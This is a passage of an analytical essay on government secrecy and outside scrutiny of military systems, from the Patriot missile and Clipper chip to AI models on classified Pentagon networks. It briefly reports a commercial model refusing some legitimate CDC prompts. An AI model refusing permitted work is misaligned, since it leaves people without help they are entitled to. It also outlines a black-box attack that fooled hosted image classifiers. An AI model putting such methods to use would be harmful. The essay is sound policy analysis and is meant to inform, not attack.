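The Army could always tell critics of the Patriot missile that it had better evidence it could not show. Congress sent people with access to check, including Steven Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. He read the classified files and wrote an unclassified critique, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992). He found evidence for every stage of the engagement in only about a third of the kills the Army claimed, and just one kill seemed to have credible data throughout.

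The Army often took the absence of reported damage as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. It relied on the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. The engineer reached the sites days or weeks after the engagements, when workers had often filled in the craters. GAO staff told the House Committee on Government Operations that some crews had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The Army also paid Raytheon $520,000 to help assess the Patriot, Raytheon's own product.

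In GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), investigators reported strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, that a warhead was destroyed in about 9% of engagements. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. The 9% is the share of engagements with a well-documented success, though people sometimes quote it as the Patriot's success rate. The true rate could be higher or lower. Israel had collected better data than the Army, and its wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country.

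So the secret evidence was worse than the public evidence, and readers who had trusted the Army because it knew more were mistaken. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*, Postol triggered the inquiry by pointing out that careful television viewers could see some of the supposed kills were misses. But he could not have established from outside that the secret evidence was worse, because only people with clearances could open the files.

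During the war there was a reasonable case for not revealing the Patriot's failures, as even Postol later said. Faith in the system calmed Israelis and helped their government stay out of the fighting. That case no longer held after the ceasefire. In March 1994 the Physical Society's public affairs panel offered to compare the tapes with the Army's classified database. The Pentagon declined in May, saying another independent review would add little. Five years later the Army's scores for individual Scuds were still classified.

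### Accusations of leaking

Raytheon officials said that Postol's article rested on classified material. He had a clearance as a part-time government consultant and had attended two classified briefings on the Patriot at Raytheon's headquarters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him* reports that he denied the charge and said he had worked entirely from videotapes and newspapers. The Army tried to classify the article after the journal had printed it, and the Defense Investigative Service opened an inquiry. By April 1992 the "secret" label had been removed, according to Science's *More controversy over Patriot missile critic* (1992).

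Postol had the same trouble again in 2000, when he wrote to the White House chief of staff, John Podesta, about a planned national missile defence. The agency running the programme began classifying his letter. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) reports Postol's complaint that three investigators then came to his office unannounced. They told him the Pentagon was concerned that the letter contained secrets. He called the visit intimidation, though an honest security officer might well have made the same visit as one trying to silence a critic. Either way, Postol's clearance exposed him to a charge that would have been much harder to bring against someone who had never attended a secret briefing.

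### Parnas and the software for a missile shield

Critics of the Patriot could at least watch it in use, but the Strategic Defense Initiative, the shield against Soviet missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983, was still mostly a plan. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, resigned from a Pentagon panel on the shield's computing. He explained why in a set of short essays, which *American Scientist* published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, arguing that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, whoever wrote it.

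Parnas first argued that programmers would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing what either would look like, because the Soviet Union would hide its designs and could change them. Supporters of the missile shield answered that intelligence would supply some of this information and that programmers could update the software. These measures would help against known decoys, but an attacker would keep its best ones hidden until it attacked.

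Parnas's next premise was that the computers, sensors and weapons would form a network, and that the attack would destroy parts of it unpredictably. The panel he had left, later known as the Eastport Group, took this seriously and in December 1985 recommended a loose structure in which groups of weapons fought almost independently, so that the failure of one group would not disable the others. Parnas replied that the groups would still need to share tracking data, and would become less independent the more they shared.

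He also held that nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, because that would require something like a nuclear war. His opponents proposed testing the parts and simulating the rest, but a simulation includes only the events its designers have thought of.

Lastly, the battle would be over in an hour or so, leaving no time to find and repair errors. In Parnas's experience, large programs became reliable only after people had used them and fixed what went wrong. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, pointed to the telephone network as a huge distributed system that worked, but the comparison is limited because telephone engineers could watch their network carry real calls every day. Even so, in January 1990 a single programming error spread failures from switch to switch and blocked about half of AT&T's long-distance calls for nine hours. The Patriot's clock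 error, which did damage only after a battery had run longer than anyone expected, was also the sort of fault Parnas had in mind.

The best reply to Parnas was that a shield did not need its owners' trust to be useful, because one that might work could make an attacker hesitate. Parnas answered that the United States would keep its nuclear missiles if it could not trust the shield, and Reagan had promised to make such weapons obsolete. His argument is therefore strong against Reagan's goal but much weaker against a modest defence meant to complicate an attack. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and had access to classified information, came close to his view. It judged that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war.

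Parnas did not need classified information because his premises followed from the shield's published mission. But those premises were not enough to estimate how likely the shield was to fail or to identify which part would fail.

### The Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society asked for access to classified information instead. It assembled a group under Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories to assess the lasers and particle beams that might shoot down missiles. The members received classified briefings, so they could compare the programme's results with what the mission required. They did not assess interceptor rockets, the software that would run a battle, or the cost.

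They found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. They expected that, even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of research to learn enough to judge whether such weapons would work. An outsider could have calculated the power required from published physics, but only someone with classified access knew how much progress the laboratories had made.

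The group finished its report in September 1986 and submitted it for classification review. The public saw it in April 1987. Officials of the missile defence programme called the conclusions too pessimistic and said the research had since advanced. The delay made that reply easier, but in this case it did little to weaken the finding, because a hundredfold gap does not close in seven months.

### The Clipper chip

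In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that police with legal authority could listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Cryptographers objected that they could not trust a cipher they were not allowed to study, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it in secret.

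In July the five reported that Skipjack was strong. Part of their case was arithmetic that anyone could check. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, while those of the existing standard, DES, had 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try:

2⁸⁰ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million

If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993. The panel reviewing Skipjack also saw no significant risk of a shortcut, but readers had to trust it on that point. The panel itself relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation because it had only weeks to work. Its report covered the cipher and left the rest of the system for later.

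Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, examined the rest. He had a sample of Tessera, a computer card built on the same scheme, and treated it as a sealed box whose responses he could observe. Before two devices could talk, the sender had to transmit a 128-bit field that would let the police recover the key for that conversation. The receiving device checked the field with a 16-bit checksum and refused to work if the check failed. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random field passes about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per try:

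65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

After that wait, on average, a user had a bogus field that the other device accepted but the police could not use. Blaze published the result in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Officials pointed out that the wait made the trick impractical for telephone calls, but it remained practical for stored files and electronic mail. The trick defeated the government's access, which was the reason for the scheme, but did not expose anyone's messages.

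The panel was right about Skipjack. Soon after the government declassified the cipher in 1998, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but the attack did not work on the full cipher. The outside expert had found the flaw because he looked at a different part of the system. An official statement that experts have reviewed a secret system therefore means little unless we know which part they reviewed.

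### Which conditions hold for military AI?

Blaze could examine a copy of the system, Parnas could point to logical limits that applied to any design, and Postol could study effects that anyone with a camera could record. Critics of military AI can draw on all three to some degree, but they seldom have enough of any one to make a solid case.

Visible effects are the hardest evidence to use. Outsiders can see that the wrong building was destroyed, just as they can see a missed Scud, but the wreckage does not show whether a program proposed the target, an analyst overrode a warning, or the map was out of date. Outsiders also cannot count the recommendations that turned out well, so they cannot calculate an error rate. When an analyst uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages, there may be nothing to film. *Stop Saying “AI”* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that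 writing about classified military systems takes "educated guesswork". Its description of MetaConstellation, a data platform made by the company Palantir, relies on Palantir's own claims. The paper also says that whether a system's use is acceptable usually depends more on the context and limits of that use than on the system itself, but outsiders know least about that context and those limits.

Arguments from logical limits carry over better. Suppose a program scans a population of one million, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of everyone else correctly:

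Fighters flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

Others flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Share of flagged people who are fighters: 990 ÷ 10,980 ≈ 9%

The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any program that searches for something rare. A critic who knows nothing about the software can work out that "99% accurate" is not good enough for this job, and that the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand before even half of the flagged people were fighters. But the critic does not know whether the real program meets that standard, or whether analysts check its output against other evidence.

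Parnas's premises fit some military AI better than others. An enemy will disguise vehicles in ways the training data did not include, and nobody can fully rehearse a major war. But staff use many AI tools daily, so they have a chance to find and correct errors, which Parnas thought a missile shield would never allow. His argument is most persuasive for software that a military keeps in reserve for a future war.

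Anyone can test a commercial language model, and some developers let people download theirs, so access to a copy looks like the most promising condition. However, the public model may differ from the one the military uses, whereas Blaze had the kind of device the government wanted people to use. The military may have trained its version further on secret data, changed its instructions, relaxed its refusals or connected it to classified databases. If outside testers find that the public model invents details when reports conflict, the military version may have the same fault, or engineers may have fixed it by making the model cite its sources. If the testers find no faults, the military version may still have some, because the changes could introduce them.

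Public tests can still help investigators decide what to check. Postol's tapes gave investigators a specific claim to check against the Army's files, and a published fault in a commercial model could do the same. Someone with access would then have to find out whether the deployed version still has the fault, how often it appears in real work, and how users respond when it does.

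## When does confidentiality make a system safer?

Confidentiality can help prevent accidents. A pilot may admit a mistake only if they will not be punished for it, an enemy can exploit a weakness that engineers have not yet repaired, and some explanations of how to make a weapon safe also reveal how to build one.

### Candour after a crash

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent the next accident, and its members may promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them or to decide legal claims. The board passes physical evidence, such as flight data and maintenance records, to a separate accident board, which questions witnesses again without that promise and writes a public report. The safety board's witness statements, conclusions and recommendations stay confidential. This protection, called the safety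 privilege, applies whether or not the information is classified.

In the leading case, *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a survivor of a B-25 crash sued a manufacturer and asked the Air Force for its investigation report. A federal appeals court held that the Air Force could withhold any information it had obtained by promising confidentiality, along with any conclusions based on that information. But the court thought the Air Force could safely release what its mechanics found when they examined the wreckage.

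In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that litigants could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get around the privilege. Captain Richard Hoover had been badly hurt ejecting from an F-106 fighter and sued the companies behind the ejection equipment. The companies requested the confidential statements, including Hoover's own, under the Act. The justices held unanimously that Exemption 5 covered the statements, because otherwise anyone could get by request what a court would refuse them in a lawsuit.

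Both courts relied on the military's account of how witnesses behave, not on data. The better evidence comes from civil aviation and mostly concerns near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then invited pilots to report such incidents, but few trusted an agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names, and it has received more than two million. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law made reporting confidential, and 980 in the year after. The law also made reporting compulsory and shielded those who reported from punishment, so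 the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

The case for confidentiality is weaker for crashes than for near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civilian accidents, routinely puts witness interviews in a public file, and American airlines still have an excellent safety record. After a crash, investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, so they can often work out what happened even if a witness holds back. Confidentiality probably matters most for a near miss that only one person noticed.

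Much of the harm from keeping safety investigations confidential falls on bereaved families. In 1975 a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold witness statements from a father whose son had died in a crash. Relatives can read the accident board's report, but they can't find out whether the safety board blamed something else, or whether commanders carried out the safety board's recommendations. Alan Diehl, a former civilian safety official at the Air Force, alleged in the 1990s that investigations had protected senior officers. Even the public findings can take years to correct. In 2000 an Osprey aircraft crashed in Arizona, killing 19 Marines. The two pilots' widows fought the official emphasis on pilot error until 2016, when the deputy defense secretary accepted that faults in the aircraft's development had probably contributed. That dispute was largely about the public account,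 so releasing the privileged statements might not have settled it.

The argument from candour would apply to an officer who nearly approved a strike on the wrong building because a program suggested it. Without a promise of confidentiality, the officer might never tell anyone. But the argument doesn't cover the program's logs or test results, which contain the same information whether or not anyone promises to keep them private. They are closer to the wreckage in *Machin*, so withholding them requires a different reason.

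### Faults an enemy could use

In June 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that Japanese depth charges were exploding too near the surface to sink American submarines. Charles Lockwood, the admiral who commanded the Pacific submarines, later blamed the remark for the loss of ten boats and 800 men. Lockwood was guessing, and the Japanese navy might have changed the settings anyway, but there is a real danger that publishing a weakness before it is repaired will help an enemy exploit it.

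The argument that keeping a system's weaknesses secret makes it safer assumes that the enemy doesn't already know them. In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to capture video from American drones, because the link was not encrypted. Officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but had assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it.

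In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 undisclosed software flaws and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data that same year and put the share at 15 to 20%. Both estimates support keeping a flaw secret while engineers prepare a repair. But they predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws, and the true rate is probably higher now.

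Suppose testers discover that a cheap disguise makes a target-recognition program overlook vehicles. An enemy who read about the disguise could use it the next day, while retraining and retesting the program might take months. Keeping the disguise secret for those months is easy to defend. Secrecy would protect less if the enemy could find the disguise without help, and researchers have found similar weaknesses in some commercial systems. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reported fooling image-recognition models hosted by Amazon and Google without seeing inside them. They queried each model, trained a substitute on its answers, and altered pictures of handwritten digits until the substitute failed. The Amazon model then misclassified 96% of the altered pictures and the Google model 89%. An enemy usually can't query a program on a classified network, so secrecy still has some value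 there.

It's harder to say when the secrecy should end. Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture can fool this kind of program, and nobody has found a general fix. If a flaw is kept secret until it is repaired, it could therefore stay secret for as long as the program is in service.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to warn the public about security weaknesses without revealing the details. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The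 companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They urged everyone to switch to the new standards and promised to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Outsiders can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). An attack that only speeds up codebreaking is harder to verify, and even when a computer has checked a proof, experts may have to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders had neither code nor a proof to check in December.

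The best defence of the December approach is that users could protect themselves without knowing which algorithm was weak. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so a bank can switch to them and drop its old algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, made a similar point about the National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December, which told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the same switch.

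But the warnings were confusing. On the day of its advisory, the NSA also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. Nobody had told the public whether the findings broke an algorithm or only weakened the assumptions behind it. Speculation grew increasingly dire without that information, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details.

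Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush the switch to post-quantum cryptography and bring down important systems. Moving quickly is also risky because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's advisory surprised him for this reason.

The warning may also have revealed the secret. On the day the advisory appeared, Valsorda (2026) compared its wording with the agency's standing recommendations in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used across the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst was less sure because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. If Valsorda was right, foreign codebreakers could have made the same inference,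 and withholding the name protected little. Otherwise, some engineers may have hurried to replace the wrong systems first.

In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and praises the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected cryptographers, for its part in a separate case in November. Anthropic had shown a finding privately to several cryptographers. When the company published it on 30 November, the group released its own assessment, having found no practical break of any deployed standard. Rumours still spread during the wait, and news of the group's existence made them worse.

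Secrecy about a finding can also turn into control over research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because rivals can do the same mathematics. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without that interest would agree. Reuters, citing two anonymous sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). It also reported that the agency was considering requiring security clearances for the work and a first look at any significant results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The NSA has pushed back on the reports (Barrett,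 *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead it was meant to protect. The companies' own account also suggests that the lead may be short. They found weaknesses separately within a few months, and although they did not say whether these were the same ones, a third laboratory could presumably find them too. Withholding the methods for a while seems well justified, but withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, and gets harder every month, because operators need the names to decide what to replace first.

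### Knowledge that is dangerous in itself

Some safety knowledge would be dangerous to disclose even after every fault was fixed. An engineer judging whether a nuclear weapon could detonate in a fire has to know how its explosives compress the plutonium, which someone trying to build a bomb also needs to know.

In 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had worked from open sources and interviews. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The judge blocked publication because he thought that wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting speech. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar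 information. The judge's reasoning is persuasive if publication adds to what a weapons programme can learn, but that was doubtful here because Morland had needed no secret documents.

This kind of secrecy can also make weapons less safe. American nuclear weapons have coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. According to the *New York Times* in 2007, the Bush administration considered sharing the technology with Pakistan but concluded that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

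The danger usually comes from revealing a system's design rather than an assessment of its safety. For example, Ray Kidder's 1991 report graded thirty types of warhead from A to D without explaining how to build any of them.

### How long do technical secrets last?

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which later studied the Patriot, reviewed the Pentagon's secrecy rules. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force and Edward Teller was a member, so it is hard to dismiss as a group of outsiders hostile to weapons work. The Defense Science Board (1970) guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on vital information staying secret for more than one year.

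If a secret lasts five years on average and is equally likely to come out in any year, the chance that it survives *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/5):

After 1 year: 82%

After 5 years: 37%

After 25 years: less than 1%

Under current rules, agencies can generally keep information classified for 25 years before it is automatically declassified. The task force estimated that a rival would nearly always learn a technical secret before the American public did.

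Secrecy has had mixed results in cryptography. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's codebreaking agency, worked out a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973. Academics in the United States reinvented it four years later, but the agency didn't acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997. IBM's designers knew in 1974 about a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES, a cipher for public use, against the attack and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not publish it until about 1990, some sixteen years later.

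The task force also thought officials underestimated how much secrecy harmed their own side. American microwave electronics and computing had advanced greatly after the government released wartime research in 1946. Secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit talented people, and their isolation from other scientists was making their work worse. The task force believed that overclassification had damaged public trust, and that the Pentagon could cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%. It wanted most research left open and secrecy concentrated on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. These were experienced judgements rather than measurements, and neither the 90% nor the five years was based on a calculation. After Seitz died, FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* said the critique was still pertinent.

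The task force nevertheless accepted much of the argument about enemies. It said it was "essential" to restrict information about major weaknesses in systems already in use, particularly before the remedies were complete. But it added that the restriction must not stop people from recognising or fixing the problem.

Cryptographers have a rule, set out by the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key in minutes but can't easily replace a machine that thousands of soldiers carry. Designers may still keep the system secret, but they shouldn't depend on its staying secret. Most cryptographers favour publishing designs, because outsiders find mistakes that designers miss, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper chip scheme.

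Open scrutiny has helped in AI as well. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against altered images and broke six completely and one partly. If the inventors had kept the designs secret, users might have trusted them for longer. But a target-recognition program has no equivalent of a key, a short number that engineers can change to restore security. Once an enemy has found a disguise that works, they may have to train a new model. Many such programs are probably insecure by Kerckhoffs's standard, and secrecy only delays the discovery of their weaknesses.

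### Capability or reputation?

A simple way to judge a secret is to ask who would act differently after learning it. The secret protects a capability if an adversary could use it to do harm it can't do now, but a reputation if the people who would act differently are mainly voters, judges, journalists or buyers. Another check is whether officials would withhold the same kind of information if the news were good. This check is imperfect, because publishing a good test result may deter an enemy, while publishing a bad one may invite an attack. Secrecy about a fault should also have an end date tied to the repair.

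The 1948 crash of a B-29 bomber is a difficult case because the accident report contained several kinds of secret. The plane caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, that October, killing nine of the thirteen people aboard, including three civilian engineers who had been helping to test secret equipment. When the engineers' widows sued, the Air Force refused to show the report even to the trial judge, arguing that disclosure would harm national security and flying safety. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the security claim without reading the report, and the families settled for less than the trial court had awarded them.

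In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers obtained a declassified copy. It revealed little about the secret equipment but recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields required to prevent engine fires. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, partly because details of the B-29's workings might have been useful to an enemy in the 1950s. However, the Soviet air force had been flying its own copy of the B-29 since the late 1940s. The widows and the court were the people most likely to act on the information about the heat shields, so withholding it mainly protected the Air Force's reputation. Withholding details of the secret equipment did protect a capability, but the Air Force could have deleted those details. The crew's statements needed a separate decision, because releasing them might have discouraged candour.

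Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target-recognition program correctly identifies 98% of vehicles in ordinary tests, but only 60% when testers apply a cheap disguise. The disguise itself is a capability secret until engineers have fixed the problem. Whether the 60% figure should also be secret is less clear. An enemy who saw it would learn that some disguise works and might search harder, although a competent enemy would probably search anyway. Legislators who saw it might delay the purchase, and commanders might forbid crews to rely on the program alone. Officials who publish only the 98% fail the good-news check and mislead both legislators and commanders. They could instead publish both figures without describing the disguise, or publish neither and give the full results to the people who decide how to use the program. After a repair, they could describe the disguise too, unless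 older versions were still in service or the new model had the same weakness.

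## What can the public learn about AI on classified military networks?

By December 2026 the public knew which companies supplied AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and some of the terms of those deals. It knew far less about what staff asked the models to do, how often the answers were wrong, and what happened as a result. Officials volunteered only part of what was known. Much of the rest became public because the Pentagon had a dispute with a supplier, journalists sued for records, and insiders talked to reporters.

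### The contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. The official announcements gave few details. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which it describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The prototypes were for fighting, intelligence, logistics and automated decisions. The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats.

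All four companies promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments instead. The Pentagon has good reason to ask for these forecasts, since a company knows its next model better than anyone else, but a supplier also has an incentive to play down anything that might lose it the contract.

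On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot forbid anything the law permits. AI companies usually publish their usage policies, so outsiders can read what ordinary customers agree not to do. When the law is the only limit, outsiders also need to know how the Pentagon's lawyers interpret it to understand what is allowed, and those interpretations can be secret.

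OpenAI published some clauses of the agreement it signed that February for work on classified networks. It said it was confident that nobody could use its models under the agreement to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause is narrower, forbidding use of the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law bans autonomous weapons, and the main Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate.

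The Pentagon can also change its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. But in the published text, the only Pentagon policy with a date is the directive cited for testing, and the words about human control have no date. Lawyers with the whole contract might conclude that OpenAI is right, but the public has only extracts. The technical limit may be a better safeguard. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use one to pick a target, although staff could still use one to choose targets before launch.

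On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a start-up called Reflection. It said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" but gave almost no other terms. As evidence of success, officials said that more than 1.3 million staff had used AI tools, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months, but these figures measure the tools' popularity and not their accuracy.

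Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Hegseth ten questions on 6 July. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked what safeguards applied to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whether staff used AI at any stage of choosing targets, and how they checked the accuracy of its output. Other questions concerned the purchase of Americans' location data and internal tests comparing different companies' models. She also asked why the Pentagon had picked Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public, so outside researchers could not test even a commercial version.

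Warren asked the Pentagon for answers by 20 July, in unclassified form where possible. Any answers she received did not make the terms generally available. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of every supplier except OpenAI.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

Even a released contract may not settle what the parties agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial chatbots refuse some requests on safety grounds. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and this version was not marked as a draft. In a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to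 an expanded P00003.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not final and the correct one would follow, but could not say when. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed the wording and removed it when the company objected. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

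OpenAI's denial is specific, and inventing it would be risky while a lawsuit might still reveal the real contract. A records office could also easily have sent the wrong file. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested party, but it printed the denials in full. Readers can't check, because the government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the 27 February version, which covers classified networks. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section.

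The disputed wording, which Khlaaf thought probably meant few safeguards or none, is less damning than it sounds. An analyst summarising reports about bomb-making needs a model that will discuss bombs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2025, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until the company helped fix the problem. It matters which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, but the clause did not list them.

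### Why the Anthropic dispute became public

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations.

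Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks without human control. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Michael later said the military would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception under Anthropic's proposal. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto.

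The government's case is stronger than its language about Anthropic might suggest. Elected officials, unlike a company, answer to voters for how the country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The reply is that Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and a customer that can leave is not subject to a veto. That reply is weaker during a war, because replacing a model may take months.

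The quarrel became public partly because it was about contract terms, which were not classified. Amodei published a long essay in January and gave the *New York Times* an interview in February. Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and anonymous people on both sides briefed reporters. At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply-chain label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation there too.

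Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made more information public than the press statements had. The government had to produce its reasons, which Michael gave in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo therefore treated the company's public argument about the safety of its product as evidence that the product was unsafe to buy.

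Nearly all of this concerned what Anthropic would permit rather than what the military had done with Claude. The main exception was a brief reference to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the model's use in a military operation. The government's file did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

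### Two courts disagree

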